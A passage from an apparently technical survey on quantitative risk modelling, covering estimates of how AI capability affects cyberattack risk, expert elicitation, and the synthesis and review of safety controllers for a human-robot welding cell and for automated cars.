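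The network represents AI capability with nodes for the scores on two cybersecurity benchmarks. The other factors depend on how hard a task the AI can solve, so a better score can change several of them at once. Murray and colleagues compare three levels: negligible help from AI, the best public results in October 2025, and an AI that solves every task in the benchmarks.

An attack succeeds only if every necessary stage succeeds, so its link to each stage is a strict "requires". The probability of each stage is conditional on the success of the stage before it. Suppose each of three stages succeeds half the time overall. If the stages are independent, the whole attack succeeds in 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 12.5% of attempts. If an attacker who completes one stage has a 90% chance of completing the next, the attack succeeds in 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 40.5% of attempts.

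Conditioning only on the previous stage is a simplification, but it is exact if that stage can succeed only after all the earlier ones have, or if the earlier ones provide no further information. Murray and colleagues note that the network can be used to calculate the overall chance of success, but not to answer arbitrary questions about how one stage affects another.

Each expert's best guess and range define a distribution. For quantities such as the number of attackers, the mean is (lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6. If an expert considers 20 most likely and anything from 10 to 90 possible, the mean is 30. Multiplying only the experts' most likely values would leave out much of the upper tail.

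The software then picks an expert at random, draws a value for every factor from that expert's distributions and multiplies the values. It repeats this many times. Some experts give high or low estimates throughout, and using one expert per draw preserves this tendency. Mixing experts within a draw would average it out and make the total look more certain than it is.

AI at the October 2025 level increased the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, most of all in phishing by amateurs. None of the four factors was consistently the main reason. The estimates rose further for an AI that could solve all the benchmark tasks.

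The estimated risk fell in two scenarios, espionage by highly capable states and ransomware attacks on large companies. The estimates came from language models playing the role of experts, which mentioned in their explanations that AI tools might mislead attackers or slow them down. Murray and colleagues also attribute the fall to the simulated experts often giving narrower and more symmetric ranges than the baseline, which has little to do with AI's real effect. If the range in the example above shrank from 10–90 to 10–30, the mean would fall from 30 to 20 even though the most likely value was still 20.

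Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers. The models also leave out improvements in defence and assume that attackers can get around an AI system's safeguards.

### How far to trust experts' probabilities

Human experts estimated the effect of AI in only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine took part. They followed the IDEA protocol, whose name stands for "investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate":

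1. Each expert worked alone and gave a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess and a level of confidence that the truth lay within the range.
2. The experts discussed their estimates and reasons in a workshop with a facilitator.
3. Each expert revised the estimates alone.
4. The researchers combined the final distributions.

Asking experts for a range makes them think about how wrong they could be, and letting them revise their estimates privately gives them less reason to defer to the most confident speaker. This takes considerable work, because ten factors at five levels of difficulty require 50 sets of estimates from each expert in each round.

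The results give reasons for caution. Experts whose best guess is far from the group's average should usually give wider ranges, unless they know something the others don't. The correlation between this distance and the width of the range averaged 0.38 but varied from 0.08 to 0.8 among the experts. One expert apparently didn't consider the baseline and gave an estimate three times lower. Another gave the same estimates for one factor at every level of difficulty. The experts agreed more on probabilities than on quantities, perhaps only because a probability cannot exceed 1.

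The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human estimates on average and never differed by more than 15%. But their estimates of quantities were up to 70% lower, and the resulting increase in total risk was sometimes less than a tenth of the human figure. They also disagreed less with each other, but this is weak evidence that they were right, because all five were personas of one language model rather than independent experts. No records exist to show which group was closer to the truth.

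When data are this scarce, *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) recommends estimating in broad bands, such as powers of ten, and writing down the assumptions. Bands make it harder to mistake a guess for a measurement, but they widen quickly when probabilities are multiplied. If an accident needs three links to hold and each probability is known only to within a factor of ten, the product is known only to within a factor of 1,000.

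For a robot or a car, test results can gradually replace expert estimates. Suppose an expert estimates that a light barrier misses 1% of operators, and the engineers give this estimate the weight of 100 trials with one miss. If the barrier then misses 3 operators in 500 tests, the new estimate is (1 + 3) / (100 + 500), or 0.67%. After a few thousand tests, the expert's opinion hardly matters. It still matters for rare events and untested combinations, which often determine the risk. Engineers can also ask the experts questions whose answers are known, and give less weight to experts whose ranges too often miss the answer.

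### Penalty points instead of probabilities

Some models don't use probabilities. In *Recursive Governance*, Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026) propose a graph of AI agents in a bank, where an arrow means that one agent uses another's output or calls it as a tool. Each agent has a risk score based on its possible impact, autonomy and tools. If an agent fails a test, every agent downstream of it is blocked. An agent's score rises by 15 points for each failed agent upstream and by 5 for each blocked one.

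In a simulation with 17 agents, the agent that coordinates trades fails and blocks six others, three of which form a chain. For comparison, the last column of the table shows the probability that the fault would reach each agent if every link passed it on half the time.

| Agent | Links from the failure | Points added | Chance that the fault arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position limit monitor | 1 | 15 | 50% |
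| Limit-breach alerting | 2 | 20 | 25% |
| Reporting formatter | 3 | 25 | 12.5% |

Each additional blocked agent on the path from the failure adds 5 points, but in a probability model it lowers the probability that the fault spreads further, because the fault could stop there. The points also don't depend on the strength of each link, so an agent that copies faulty data without checking it gets the same penalty as one that checks the data first.

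Points are easy to calculate and need no data, but an engineer can't use them to work out how often harm will occur or to weigh a failure against the cost of preventing it. Narayanan and Nagaraj use them only to report severity. An agent is blocked only if a path leads to it from a failure, so the point values of 15 and 5 don't affect which agents are blocked. This cautious rule treats every link as though it might pass on a fault. In a bank, it may be reasonable to stop six agents until someone has checked them, but a robot or car that stopped for every possible fault upstream would rarely complete a task.

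Agents can also use each other's output in a circle, but this graph, like a Bayesian network, does not allow loops. Narayanan and Nagaraj solve this by making a separate copy of each agent for every round. The same approach works for the welding cell, where the robot stops, restarts and may meet the operator again. With one copy of HRW for each time step, an arrow can run from the earlier copy to the later one without forming a loop.

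## Using the dependencies to choose mitigations during operation

When an operator walks towards a running welder, the safety controller can cut the power, hold the robot still or slow it down. A Bayesian network can estimate how likely an accident is after each response, but it doesn't specify what to do in every situation the welding cell can get into, or when work may resume. In 2020, Gleirscher and Calinescu treated this planning problem as a search through possible controllers for the cell. They built the dependencies into the conditions under which a controller detects a danger and responds to it.

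### Markov decision processes and policies

A Markov chain is a set of states with a probability for each step from one state to the next. *Adaptive Human-Robot Collaborative Missions using Hybrid Task Planning* (2025) defines a Markov decision process (MDP) as a Markov chain with actions added. Each state has one or more actions, and each action has its own probabilities for the next state. A policy assigns an action to every state. Fixing a policy removes the choices, so the MDP becomes an ordinary Markov chain, and software can calculate how often it ends in an accident.

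The probabilities depend only on the current state, so the state has to include any history that matters. The phases of the risk factors record this history. For example, "HRW mitigated" means that the controller has stopped the robot at the bench and has not yet restarted it.

Gleirscher gives these illustrative inputs for the cell in the Yap paper:

- The range finder misses 5% of entries.
- When entry is not permitted, the operator enters anyway in 20% of cases.
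- Leaving the cell while HC (the operator is close to the welding spot) is active ends in a mishap 5% of the time.

A simplified example shows how a policy changes the risk. Suppose the welder is running, entry is forbidden, and any operator who enters walks straight up to the welding spot. Suppose also that a stop always comes in time.

| | Keep working | Stop when the range finder detects someone |
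|---|---|---|
| Chance that work stops | 0 | 0.2 × 0.95 = 19% |
| Chance of a mishap | 0.2 × 0.05 = 1% | 0.2 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.05% |

The second policy prevents 19 out of 20 mishaps but makes 20 stops for each one it prevents. No policy that acts only after a detection can get below 0.05%, because the controller cannot respond to an entry that the sensor missed.

Using Gleirscher and Calinescu's guesses of 10% for wrong entry and 20% for a mishap doubles both mishap figures. In the Yap paper, the entry command uses 20%, but a comment beside it still gives 10%.

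### From a process model to a controller

The search uses Yap together with PRISM, a probabilistic model checker. PRISM calculates the probability that a model has a stated property, and it can also search an MDP for a good policy. Gleirscher divides the work into 12 steps, which amount to seven tasks:

1. The engineer writes every action of the robot, the welder and the operator as a guarded command, which has a name, a condition and an effect. The robot can move to the bench, for example, only while it is exchanging a workpiece, and only in certain safety modes.
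2. The engineer describes the risk factors and their links in Yap's language, and gives each action a risk score that counts while a factor is active. With HC active, walking up to the welding spot scores 7 and a welding step scores 10.
3. Chance events go into the process model. The command for entering the cell sets the range finder to "near" with probability 0.95 and otherwise leaves its reading unchanged.
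4. The engineer lists possible mitigations and resumptions for each factor. HS (the operator is in the safeguarded area) has three mitigations, from slowing the robot to an emergency stop, each with scores for disruption, nuisance and effort.
5. Yap translates all this into guarded commands and inserts them at marked places in the process model. The result is an MDP.
6. PRISM searches the MDP for policies that do best on the chosen scores, if necessary within a limit on risk.
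7. PRISM checks the chosen policy for further properties, such as the average chance of getting from a dangerous state to a safe one without an accident. This is a separate task because PRISM could not combine all the objectives and constraints in one query.

The controller is the part of the policy that covers its own actions. In their 2022 journal paper, Gleirscher and colleagues fixed the order of its response. It first changes the safety mode, then changes the activity, and then warns the operator. Once the operator has left, it switches off the warning, relaxes the safety mode and resumes the activity.

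### Ranking safety modes and activities

A controller that is already responding to one danger should not relax that response when it detects another. Yap prevents this with two risk gradient tables, one for safety modes and one for activities. Each entry is the change in risk when the cell switches from one mode or activity to another. A positive number means the switch lowers risk, and the reverse switch has the same number with the opposite sign.

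Gleirscher compares six safety modes, which takes 15 entries. All 15 turn out to be differences between the levels in this table:

| Safety mode | What it does | Level of protection |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | No extra limits | 0 |
| Speed and separation monitoring | The robot adapts its speed to the operator's distance | 1 |
| Hand-guided operation | The robot moves only when the operator guides it | 2 |
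| Power and force limiting | The robot works with limited power and force | 2 |
| Safety-rated monitored stop | The robot stands still but keeps its power | 3 |
| Stopped | An emergency stop | 4 |

Switching from a monitored stop to speed and separation monitoring therefore scores 1 − 3 = −2. The activities also have a single ranking by risk level, with off at 0, idle at 1, exchanging a workpiece at 3 and welding at 5. Switching from welding to exchanging a workpiece scores 5 − 3 = 2, which is an improvement.

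For a mitigation, the controller switches to the requested mode only if the entry is zero or positive. For example, if HS calls for speed and separation monitoring while the robot is in a monitored stop, the robot stays stopped. For a resumption, the controller picks the most permissive mode that is acceptable given all active or mitigated factors.

Engineers find it easier to judge which of two modes is safer than to put an absolute number on each. But a single ranking then has to cover every danger. Limiting the arm's force makes a collision milder but does nothing about welding sparks, yet the table lists it as two levels safer than normal operation for both dangers.

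### When one response blocks another

Because mitigating HRW (operator and robot both at the bench) blocks the mitigations of HS and HC, the response to an operator who steps from the bench into the safeguarded area could be delayed. The generated commands show how the controller deals with this:

1. The light barrier detects the operator at the bench. HRW becomes active, and the controller puts the robot into a monitored stop and displays a notice to leave.
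2. The operator leaves the bench but goes into the safeguarded area. HRW is now mitigated, and HS needs a response.
3. The HS command that Gleirscher prints has two main conditions: HS is active, and the cell is in normal mode. The cell is in a monitored stop, so the command has to wait. The guard doesn't mention HRW at all. The safety mode works as the lock.
4. HRW can resume because the operator is no longer at the bench. Its preferred mode is normal, but HS is active, so the controller chooses a stricter one.

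Leaving out the conditions on other factors, the guard for the last step reads:

```
if   HRW is mitigated and HS is active
     and the operator is not at the bench
     and the notice to leave the bench is off
then switch to speed and separation monitoring
     and let HRW move on towards inactive
```

The robot can therefore start moving again while someone is in the area, but only at a speed that suits the person's distance. Yap generates a separate command for each combination of risk state and current safety mode, and the printed command starts from normal mode.

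The same listing has a weak point, because HS can become active only in normal mode, the only mode that counts as "working". If the operator walks in during the monitored stop, HS stays inactive, and the condition that makes the controller cautious is false. By the rules above, HRW would then resume straight to normal mode, and the controller would detect HS only afterwards. Checking the range finder before the restart would fix this. The 2022 version has a similar check for HC, which can resume only when nobody is in the safeguarded area and both HS and HRW are at least mitigated.

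### The 2020 evaluation

Gleirscher and Calinescu ran three searches on each version of their model, which had from one to seven risk factors. Search A maximised use of the safety controller and search B maximised productivity, and both also aimed to finish the tasks. Search C looked for the controller with the best effort and nuisance scores. PRISM restricted minimising costs in an MDP, so they maximised these two scores and counted a high nuisance score as good.

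For each policy, the table shows the chance of reaching safety without an accident, averaged over all states in which the controller had sensed a danger.

| Factor added | States in the MDP | Transitions | Search A | Search B | Search C | Slowest search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HC | 322 | 1,031 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0.15 s |
| HS | 930 | 3,483 | 66% | 88% | 98% | 0.9 s |
| WS | 1,088 | 3,865 | 29% | 80% | 100% | 2.1 s |
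| HRW | 7,675 | 33,322 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 13.3 s |
| HW | 21,281 | 98,694 | 100% | 71% | 100% | 46.6 s |
| RT | 21,965 | 100,133 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 53.8 s |
| RC | 21,670 | 102,263 | 94% | 72% | 100% | 51.1 s |

Search C did best because it rewarded only the controller's actions, which in effect let the controller act before anyone else. In searches A and B, rewards for getting work done competed with rewards for reducing risk. With all seven factors, both searches produced policies in which at least one dangerous state always led to an accident.

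The 100% figures are weaker evidence than they seem. PRISM chooses actions for everyone in the model, including the operator, so a policy can be free of accidents partly because PRISM chose operator actions that avoid them. Gleirscher and Calinescu acknowledge that a high score does not prove that the controller is effective. The averages also give each dangerous state the same weight, however rarely it occurs, and with seven factors they cover only 22 to 36 states. The formula uses a weak until, so a run that never reaches safety still counts as a success if no accident happens. In the Yap paper, the mishap for HC happens when the operator leaves the cell, so an operator who stayed beside the welder forever would count as safe from it.

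### The 2022 results and the simulated cell

For the journal version, Gleirscher and colleagues replaced the operator's free choices with random ones and made the controller and the other actors take turns. The search could then vary only the controller and settings such as the loudness of an alarm. They ran the search with EvoChecker, which improves a set of candidate designs over many generations. If no candidate meets the safety limits, EvoChecker relaxes them and returns a solution, so the engineer has to check whether it meets the original limits.

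With the three factors HC, HS and HRW, the average chance of avoiding an accident from a dangerous state rose from 87% without a controller to 97% with one. The average chance of an accident therefore fell by 77%. For the worst state, the chance of avoiding an accident stayed at 63%.

They also compared controllers with different responses, using the earlier MDP method. Productivity and risk are total scores over 50 steps.

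| Response to HRW | Response to HS | Productivity | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | Stop | 37.06 | 0 |
| Limit power and force | Stop | 44.75 | 9 |
| Stop | Limit power and force | 46.26 | 49 |
| Stop | Monitor speed and separation | 48.15 | 59 |
| Limit power and force | Limit power and force | 49.90 | 58 |
| Limit power and force | Monitor speed and separation | 51.42 | 68 |
| No controller | No controller | 64.19 | 291 |

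The most productive controller is about 40% more productive than the one that always stops. It is 20% less productive than having no controller (the paper incorrectly states 25%). The fourth row is a poor choice, since the fifth has both higher productivity and lower risk. The second row looks like the best compromise because it gains 7.69 points of productivity over always stopping and adds 9 points of risk, whereas moving to the third row gains only 1.51 more points of productivity and adds another 40 points of risk.

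The response to HC is missing from the table because it made no difference to either score. This is probably because HC requires HS to have occurred, so the controller has usually responded to HS by the time the operator gets close to the welder.

A separate search with EvoChecker added nuisance as a third objective and produced a Pareto front, a set of designs none of which can improve on one objective without getting worse on another. Two controllers had minimal risk and low nuisance but low productivity. Four had low nuisance with medium risk and productivity. Those with high productivity and low nuisance tended to be the riskiest.

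Gleirscher and colleagues then tested a controller in a digital twin, a simulation that mirrors the cell and can exchange data with it. In 100 tests, a simulated operator reached across the workbench and then walked to the welder, waiting for random lengths of time along the way. The controller detected and mitigated the dangers correctly every time. Its slowest cycle took about 40 milliseconds. Covid-19 restrictions limited access to the laboratory, so the team did not test the controller on the physical cell.

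Gleirscher and colleagues also tried a case outside the model's assumptions, with one operator at the bench while a second walked to the welder. The controller handled the danger at the bench but did not warn the second operator, and the welder kept running. The generated code shows how a dependency can cause this. The model treats HRW and HC as mutually exclusive, so Yap adds "HRW is not active" to the formula for detecting HC. As long as the first operator shares the bench with the robot, the controller ignores a range finder reading of "close". They conclude that a cell with several operators would need revised models, for example with fewer dependencies between the factors.

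### A car leaving a tunnel

A welding robot can nearly always stop, but a car in a tunnel often has to keep driving. *From Hazard Analysis to Hazard Mitigation Planning* gives an example of this, in which one of the autopilot's sensors fails while the car is taking the tunnel exit at 30 to 90 km/h, with the driver seated and a crossing ahead.

The goal is the "safest possible state", meaning a state from which no further mitigation leads to a better one. Repairing the sensor would lead to a better state, but the car can't do that in a tunnel. The ranking of states doesn't compare two mitigations of the same hazard, so the planner can't use it to choose between switching to simpler driver assistance and handing over to the driver. For that choice, it needs a separate risk value, which is the probability of a mishap multiplied by its severity. The formula uses the severity of the mildest mishap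 that could follow, so a car that might either scrape a barrier or crash fatally gets the severity of the scrape. A cautious planner should use the severity of the worst mishap instead.

The proposed planner would keep searching the graph for the lowest-risk path to safety while the car drives. Unlike a policy, a path includes no instructions for what to do if a step fails. This matters in the example, where switching off the autopilot and handing over to the driver has an illustrative success rate of only 50%. The example is a worked design with invented weights, and it included no automatic search for a controller and no test in a vehicle.

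### What the guarantees assume, and what followed

The probabilities are the weakest part of the evidence because they are best guesses. Gleirscher and colleagues argue that the choice of controller depends more on which actions are riskier than on exact numbers. That argument reasonably supports the ranking, but not the 97% figure. In the simplified example, if the range finder missed 10% of entries instead of 5%, the policies would stay in the same order but the remaining mishaps would double.

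In *Complete Test of Synthesised Safety Supervisors for Robots and Autonomous Systems*, the guarantee holds only if the probabilities are conservative. Later researchers have tried to replace guesses about the operator's behaviour with data. *Stochastic Decision-Making Framework for Human-Robot Collaboration in Industrial Applications* (2026) presents a method that learns its model of the human from observations, but tests it only on a simulated case.

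The other main assumption is correct detection. The Yap model includes a 5% chance of missing an operator who enters, but its conditions for restarting use the operator's true location, which a real controller has no direct access to. HRW resumes only when the operator is actually away from the bench, whatever the light barrier detects. The model therefore cannot produce the accident in which the barrier fails after the stop and the robot restarts onto the operator's arm. The 2026 framework uses a partially observable MDP, in which the true state is hidden and the controller must act on uncertain observations. Such a model could include this accident, but finding good policies takes far more computation.

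The guarantees also depend on how people behave. The cell's model assumes a trained operator who makes mistakes but doesn't act maliciously. According to *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), other researchers model the human as an adversary, a collaborator or a person with uncertain behaviour. Treating the operator as an adversary gives the strongest guarantee, because it covers the worst possible behaviour. However, the safest response to an operator who is trying to get hurt is to keep the robot switched off, which would make a shared workbench hard to justify.

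Searching for controllers in this way has since become common. *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) describes a clear trend in robotics from checking finished designs to generating controllers that meet a specification. One use is planning for underwater vehicles that collect data from sensor networks.

A correct policy can still be implemented incorrectly. In 2021, Gleirscher and Jan Peleska generated C++ code for the cell's controller, along with tests that detect any deviation from the model, provided that the code has the same number of control states and the same conditions as the model. *Safe-ROS* (2025) puts a separate, formally verified safety system in charge of an unverified robot controller, and tests this on a mobile robot for nuclear inspection. In the tested version, the two systems shared hardware and some software, so one fault could have disabled both.

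Rashid (2026), in *LeanSafeHRC*, avoids the translation step by writing the monitor in Lean, where the same definitions can be run as a program and used in machine-checked proofs. The monitor combines distance, speed, force and emergency signals into one of four risk levels and picks the least restrictive action allowed at that level. Because there is only one level at a time, one response cannot block another, but the monitor also cannot choose different responses for the bench and the welder. Rashid proves that the monitor never lets the robot continue normally when the risk level forbids it. The proof does not cover the sensors or the choice of thresholds, so if a sensor reading places an operator at twice their true distance, the monitor can follow its rules and still choose an action that is too weak.

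## Checking the model for errors and gaps

A proof about a controller applies to the real cell only if the model behind it is right, so someone has to check the model, preferably a reviewer who did not build it. The main task is to find wrong links, because a wrong link can remove an accident from the model, and the output will not show that the accident is missing.

### How a wrong link hides an accident

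Gleirscher proves that constraints only remove behaviour from a model, so adding a link can only make it easier for the model to pass a check that something never happens. A model in which nothing can happen would pass every such check.

The road example by Gleirscher and colleagues shows the effect with two factors. A collision requires a near-collision, which they define as an object on the car's planned path that is closer than the safe braking distance. Without the rule, there are two ways to a collision:

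1. All clear → near-collision → collision
2. All clear → collision

The rule wrongly removes the second path, since a car waiting at a traffic light can be hit from behind with nothing ahead of it. Their table of driving situations also includes a vehicle following the car. If a reviewer asks whether the car always has a chance to brake or swerve before a collision, adding the rule changes the answer from no to yes, although the car is the same. Defining near-collisions from every direction, or limiting the rule to obstacles ahead, would fix this.

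The error can also affect the system in operation. In the 2021 version, an event that would break a constraint does not change the model's state. A monitor built this way could receive the signal of the rear impact and still report that all is clear. It should log every such event, because each one is direct evidence against a link.

Checks that something can still happen, such as "the robot can always return to work", work the other way round and can fail after someone adds a link. A reviewer needs both kinds of check.

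### Contradictions and their symptoms

Two links that each look reasonable can together rule out a factor. The usual sign is that the factor never becomes active, and no error message appears.

| Links | Symptom | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| A requires B, and B requires A | Each must already be active before the other starts, so neither can start | Use the same-state reading if they always occur together; otherwise find out which comes first |
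| A causes B, and A prevents B | A can never be active | Replace one link with a probability if B follows only sometimes |
| A requires B, and B prevents A | A never starts, or lasts for one step | Require only that B has been active before |
| A requires both B and C, which exclude each other | A never starts | Check whether "at least one of" was meant |

The search for the first contradiction has to begin with every factor inactive. If A and B require each other and both begin active, each keeps satisfying the other's condition and the search misses the contradiction. The same happens with longer loops, such as A requires B, B requires C and C requires A. A loop is harmless if one of its factors can also start through an alternative condition outside the loop.

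The effect of the second contradiction depends on the version of the framework and the reading of "prevents". With the 2019 relation for "causes" and a two-way exclusion, A can never be active. The 2021 relation lets A start only when B is already mitigated, so a quick test may miss the problem. With the 2019 relation and the one-way reading of "prevents", A and B can start in the same step, and the "prevents" link has no effect.

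Gleirscher's 2019 slides contain a contradiction if their links are interpreted using the formulas from the paper of the same year. In the driving model, an "inevitable collision state" causes a collision, and the collision both requires and excludes that state. Whenever the state is active, the collision must be active too, but an active collision makes the state inactive. The state can therefore never be active, and neither can the collision, because it requires that state.

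Yap's graph does reach the collision, through one step that combines both factors. Yap evidently interprets the links more loosely than the formulas define them. But the graph has no state in which a collision is inevitable and has not happened yet, so the emergency brake that the script assigns to this state is never used. Searching for unused mitigations can reveal gaps like this one.

Requirements on the controller can contradict each other as well. Thomas's procedure for STPA lists the states in which giving a command is hazardous and, separately, those in which withholding it is hazardous. If a state appears on both lists, the controller has no safe choice. This could happen in the welding cell if the arm pressed the operator against the bench, because stopping would trap the person and continuing would crush them. The design then has to keep the cell from reaching that state.

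### Four mismatches between the rules, the factors and the real cell

The constraints, the state machines of the individual factors and the real process each determine which steps are possible. Gleirscher names four ways they can differ.

| Name in 2019 | Disagreement | Example | What to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensible | The constraints permit a step that the factor does not have | RT could become mitigated, but the model has no mitigation for it | Drop the step or add the missing mitigation |
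| Violent | A factor has a step that a constraint forbids | HC could start while HRW is active | Remove the step only if there is good evidence for the constraint |
| Imperceptible | The real process takes a step that the model lacks | A log shows a colleague at the welder while the operator is at the bench | Correct the model |
| Unrealised | The model has a step that the real process never takes | The operator reaches the welder through a gate that is locked during welding | Keep the step unless there is a physical reason to remove it |

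The first mismatch belongs on the reviewer's list. Gleirscher and colleagues argue in both versions of the framework that it cannot occur, because every factor accepts every event, but they later mention that incompletely specified factors may lead to it. Accepting every event also does not mean that a factor can reach every phase. For instance, no factor goes straight from inactive to mitigated, yet a model without constraints does not rule out that step.

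The 2021 definitions also rename "violent" steps "irrelevant" and narrow the third mismatch to steps that neither the constraints nor the factors allow. This changes the result for the colleague at the welder, where HC's own state machine allows the step but the rule about HRW forbids it. Under the 2019 definitions, the step is both violent and imperceptible, so it counts as something real that the model lacks. Under the 2021 definitions, it is only "irrelevant". The 2019 definitions are better for a review because they draw attention to the errors that hide accidents.

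Gleirscher suggests removing unrealised steps because they add little. This is risky if a step just hasn't occurred yet. An event that has not occurred in 1,000 work cycles could still have a probability of about 0.3% per cycle, using the usual 95% confidence limit of 3 divided by the number of trials.

When a real run breaks the expected order, Gleirscher's slides give three possible explanations: the sensors could not observe part of what happened, the monitor is incomplete, or the machine is in a context that the model doesn't fit. For example, if a log shows HC without an earlier HS, the range finder may have read "far" and then "close" with no reading in between, so the log would be missing HS even though the rule is right.

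### Can every accident still happen?

Software should be able to find a path from the state where all factors are inactive to every accident on the list. Someone listed each accident because they thought it was possible, so if no path to it exists, either that person or a constraint is wrong.

Not every combination of factors has to be reachable. In the road model by Gleirscher and colleagues, the state in which all four factors are active is unreachable. That combination is plausible, because a misfiring airbag could make a driver lose control, nearly hit something and then collide. The model instead puts the collision in a separate state, which is acceptable if the analysis ends at the collision. Whenever a plausible combination is missing, the reviewer should ask for a reason of this kind.

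The paths themselves need checking too. In the slides, a risk model is valid if every path to an accident includes a mitigation, and Gleirscher lists three things to prove for each path:

1. The last state before the accident is an actual cause of it.
2. The machine can recognise the earlier dangerous state.
3. The mitigation makes the last state before the accident less likely.

The second condition fails when an operator walks up to the welder undetected by the range finder. The definition has a weakness, because an error can make a model valid. For example, the rule about near-collisions removes the only path on which the car has no chance to react.

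Reviewers can also check cut sets in the opposite direction, starting from stories of how someone could get hurt. They ask people who work in the cell for these stories before showing them the fault tree, then look for a minimal cut set that fits each one. If the arm touches someone in a story that fits none of RT's cut sets, this suggests that the model is missing a cause. Stories about other kinds of harm, such as a workpiece falling on someone's foot, suggest that it is missing an accident.

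### Removing links from the welding cell

A link-removal test takes out one link, lists the accident paths that appear and asks whether each could really happen. The rule for RC (the arm collides harshly with the operator) is a good candidate, because Gleirscher and Calinescu present it as an assumption. Four links matter here:

- **Lower limit:** at least two of HRW, HS and HC are active before RC.
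- **Upper limit:** at most two of them are active before RC.
- **Exclusion:** HRW and HC are never active together.
- **Nesting:** HC is active only while HS is active.

Each of the three dangers can be active or inactive, which gives eight combinations. The table shows how many of these can occur and how many can lead to RC.

| Links removed | Can occur | Can lead to RC | New starting points for RC |
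|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 2 | – |
| Lower limit | 5 | 5 | No danger, HRW alone, HS alone |
| Upper limit | 5 | 2 | None |
| Exclusion | 6 | 2 | None |
| Nesting | 6 | 2 | None |
| Upper limit and exclusion | 6 | 3 | All three |
| Exclusion and nesting | 8 | 3 | HRW and HC without HS |

The lower limit of two active dangers has the largest effect, and it is probably wrong. A fast-moving arm can hit an operator hard at the shared bench while HRW is the only active danger. Whether a collision is harsh depends more on speed and force than on the number of dangers. Replacing "exactly two" with "at least two" does not fix this, so the rule should be "at least one", with the arm's speed as a further condition.

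Removing only the upper limit or only the exclusion changes nothing, because the remaining link still rules out the collision with all three dangers active. Removing both reveals that collision, which becomes possible when a second person is in the cell. A reviewer who removed the links only one at a time might therefore conclude that neither matters.

Pairs of constraints are therefore worth testing too. The full seven-factor model has 15 constraints, and so 105 pairs. The slowest controller search on that model took 51 seconds, and even at that speed searching all the pairs would take about an hour and a half. Deciding whether each new path is real would take longer.

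### Varying the probabilities

Link removal tests the model's strict rules. The table shows a sensitivity test, which changes the numbers instead, for the shared bench's small Bayesian network. It uses an assumed company limit of contact in at most 0.5% of cycles. The rows for a failed stop and a working stop apply when HRW is active.

| Input doubled | Chance of contact per cycle | Within the limit? |
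|---|---|---|
| None | 0.385% | Yes |
| How often HRW occurs | 0.67% | No |
| How often the stop is out of order | 0.58% | No |
| Contact with a failed stop | 0.585% | No |
| Contact with a working stop | 0.48% | Yes |
| Contact without HRW | 0.475% | Yes |
| All five | 2.12% | No |

Better data on the first three inputs could change the decision, so those inputs deserve the most effort. Doubling all the inputs together raises the risk by a factor of 5.5, far more than the sum of the separate increases, because several inputs multiply each other. Testing one input at a time can therefore make a model look more robust than it is.

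Doubling each input is a convenient start, but each should then vary over its own plausible range. An engineer can count in about a week how often people share the bench, but an estimate of how often the stop fails may be wrong by a factor of ten. Varying the inputs this way won't reveal a path whose probability is set to zero, since any multiple of zero is still zero. Such paths need a separate check, and so does the assumption of independence.

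### Comparison with simulation and incident records

The reviewer compares the model with a recorded incident by translating the record into phases and following it through the model one step at a time. If the model forbids a step, the reviewer stops there and questions the constraint that rules it out. Near misses are also useful because they are more common than accidents and usually follow the same path up to the last step.

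The model can also be checked by comparing its predicted frequencies with observed ones. If the bench model predicts contact in 0.385% of cycles, 10,000 cycles should produce about 38 contacts, and random variation would normally put the count between 26 and 51. A count of 70 would mean that something in the model is wrong. Severe accidents are too rare for this comparison, so it is better to compare how often HRW, HS and HC occur.

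A simulation can test a model only where their assumptions differ. If the simulator has a single operator, no number of runs will show what happens with two. The team that tested the cell's controller in a digital twin found the most serious gap by adding a second operator, which the model excluded.

### Accidents in which nothing fails

Supporters of STPA object that methods such as fault tree analysis look for failures, but accidents can also happen when every part works as designed. Thomas calls these component interaction accidents and argues that they have become more common as systems have grown more complex. *Missing no Interaction* makes the same criticism of fault trees and of a variant of FMEA, which it describes as poorly suited to unsafe interactions and human factors.

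The restart problem in the 2020 Yap model is an example. If an operator walks into the safeguarded area during a monitored stop, the robot can return to normal operation while the operator is still there, even though the sensors work and the software follows its specification. A fault tree whose basic events are "the range finder misses the operator" and "the controller reacts too late" does not include this accident.

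A risk factor doesn't have to be a failure. Gleirscher defines hazards as any kind of dangerous event, with faults as a special case, and HRW is an interaction between two parties who are both doing their jobs. An engineer could add "the robot restarts with someone in the area" as a factor and link it to RT. This answers the objection to the notation, but someone still has to think of the interaction, and STPA is designed to help with that.

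The results of an STPA can also go into a dependency model. *STPA for Autonomous Vehicle Safety in Traffic Systems* examines an automated vehicle turning left across traffic at a junction without signals, and organises the causes of unsafe commands as a network of hazardous factors. *AV-SLAF* (2025) applies an STPA-based method to autonomous port vehicles and produces 84 pairs of performance limitations and triggering conditions. It also produces a partial cause tree that shows dependencies between the parts of the planning and control software.

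Few numerical comparisons with fault trees exist. The most direct is still the Stuttgart student experiment, *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques*, in which STPA was more effective but slower than fault trees and FMEA. Three groups of seven students analysed the software for train doors, anti-lock brakes and an aircraft collision avoidance system, and found the methods about equally easy to use. The experiment measured effectiveness by the number of different safety requirements, so it does not show whether STPA's additional requirements concerned the worst accidents.

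The same paper describes an earlier comparison in which Leveson, the developer of STPA, and her colleagues applied the method to an aircraft's wheel brakes. They found hazards that the standard aerospace process had missed, especially in software, human factors and operations. This supports the objection, although a method's developers are likely to be unusually good at applying it.

*Using STPA in Compliance with ISO 26262 for Developing a Safe Architecture* (2017) reports larger numbers from a fully automated vehicle project at Continental: 24 accidents, 176 hazards, 27 unsafe control actions and 129 unsafe scenarios. It gives no matching counts for a fault tree, so we can't tell how much a fault tree would have missed. Numbers this large also create a practical difficulty for the reply. If each of the 176 hazards became a factor with three phases, the risk space would have about 10⁸⁴ states,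 so engineers would have to divide the model by driving situation and combine related hazards.

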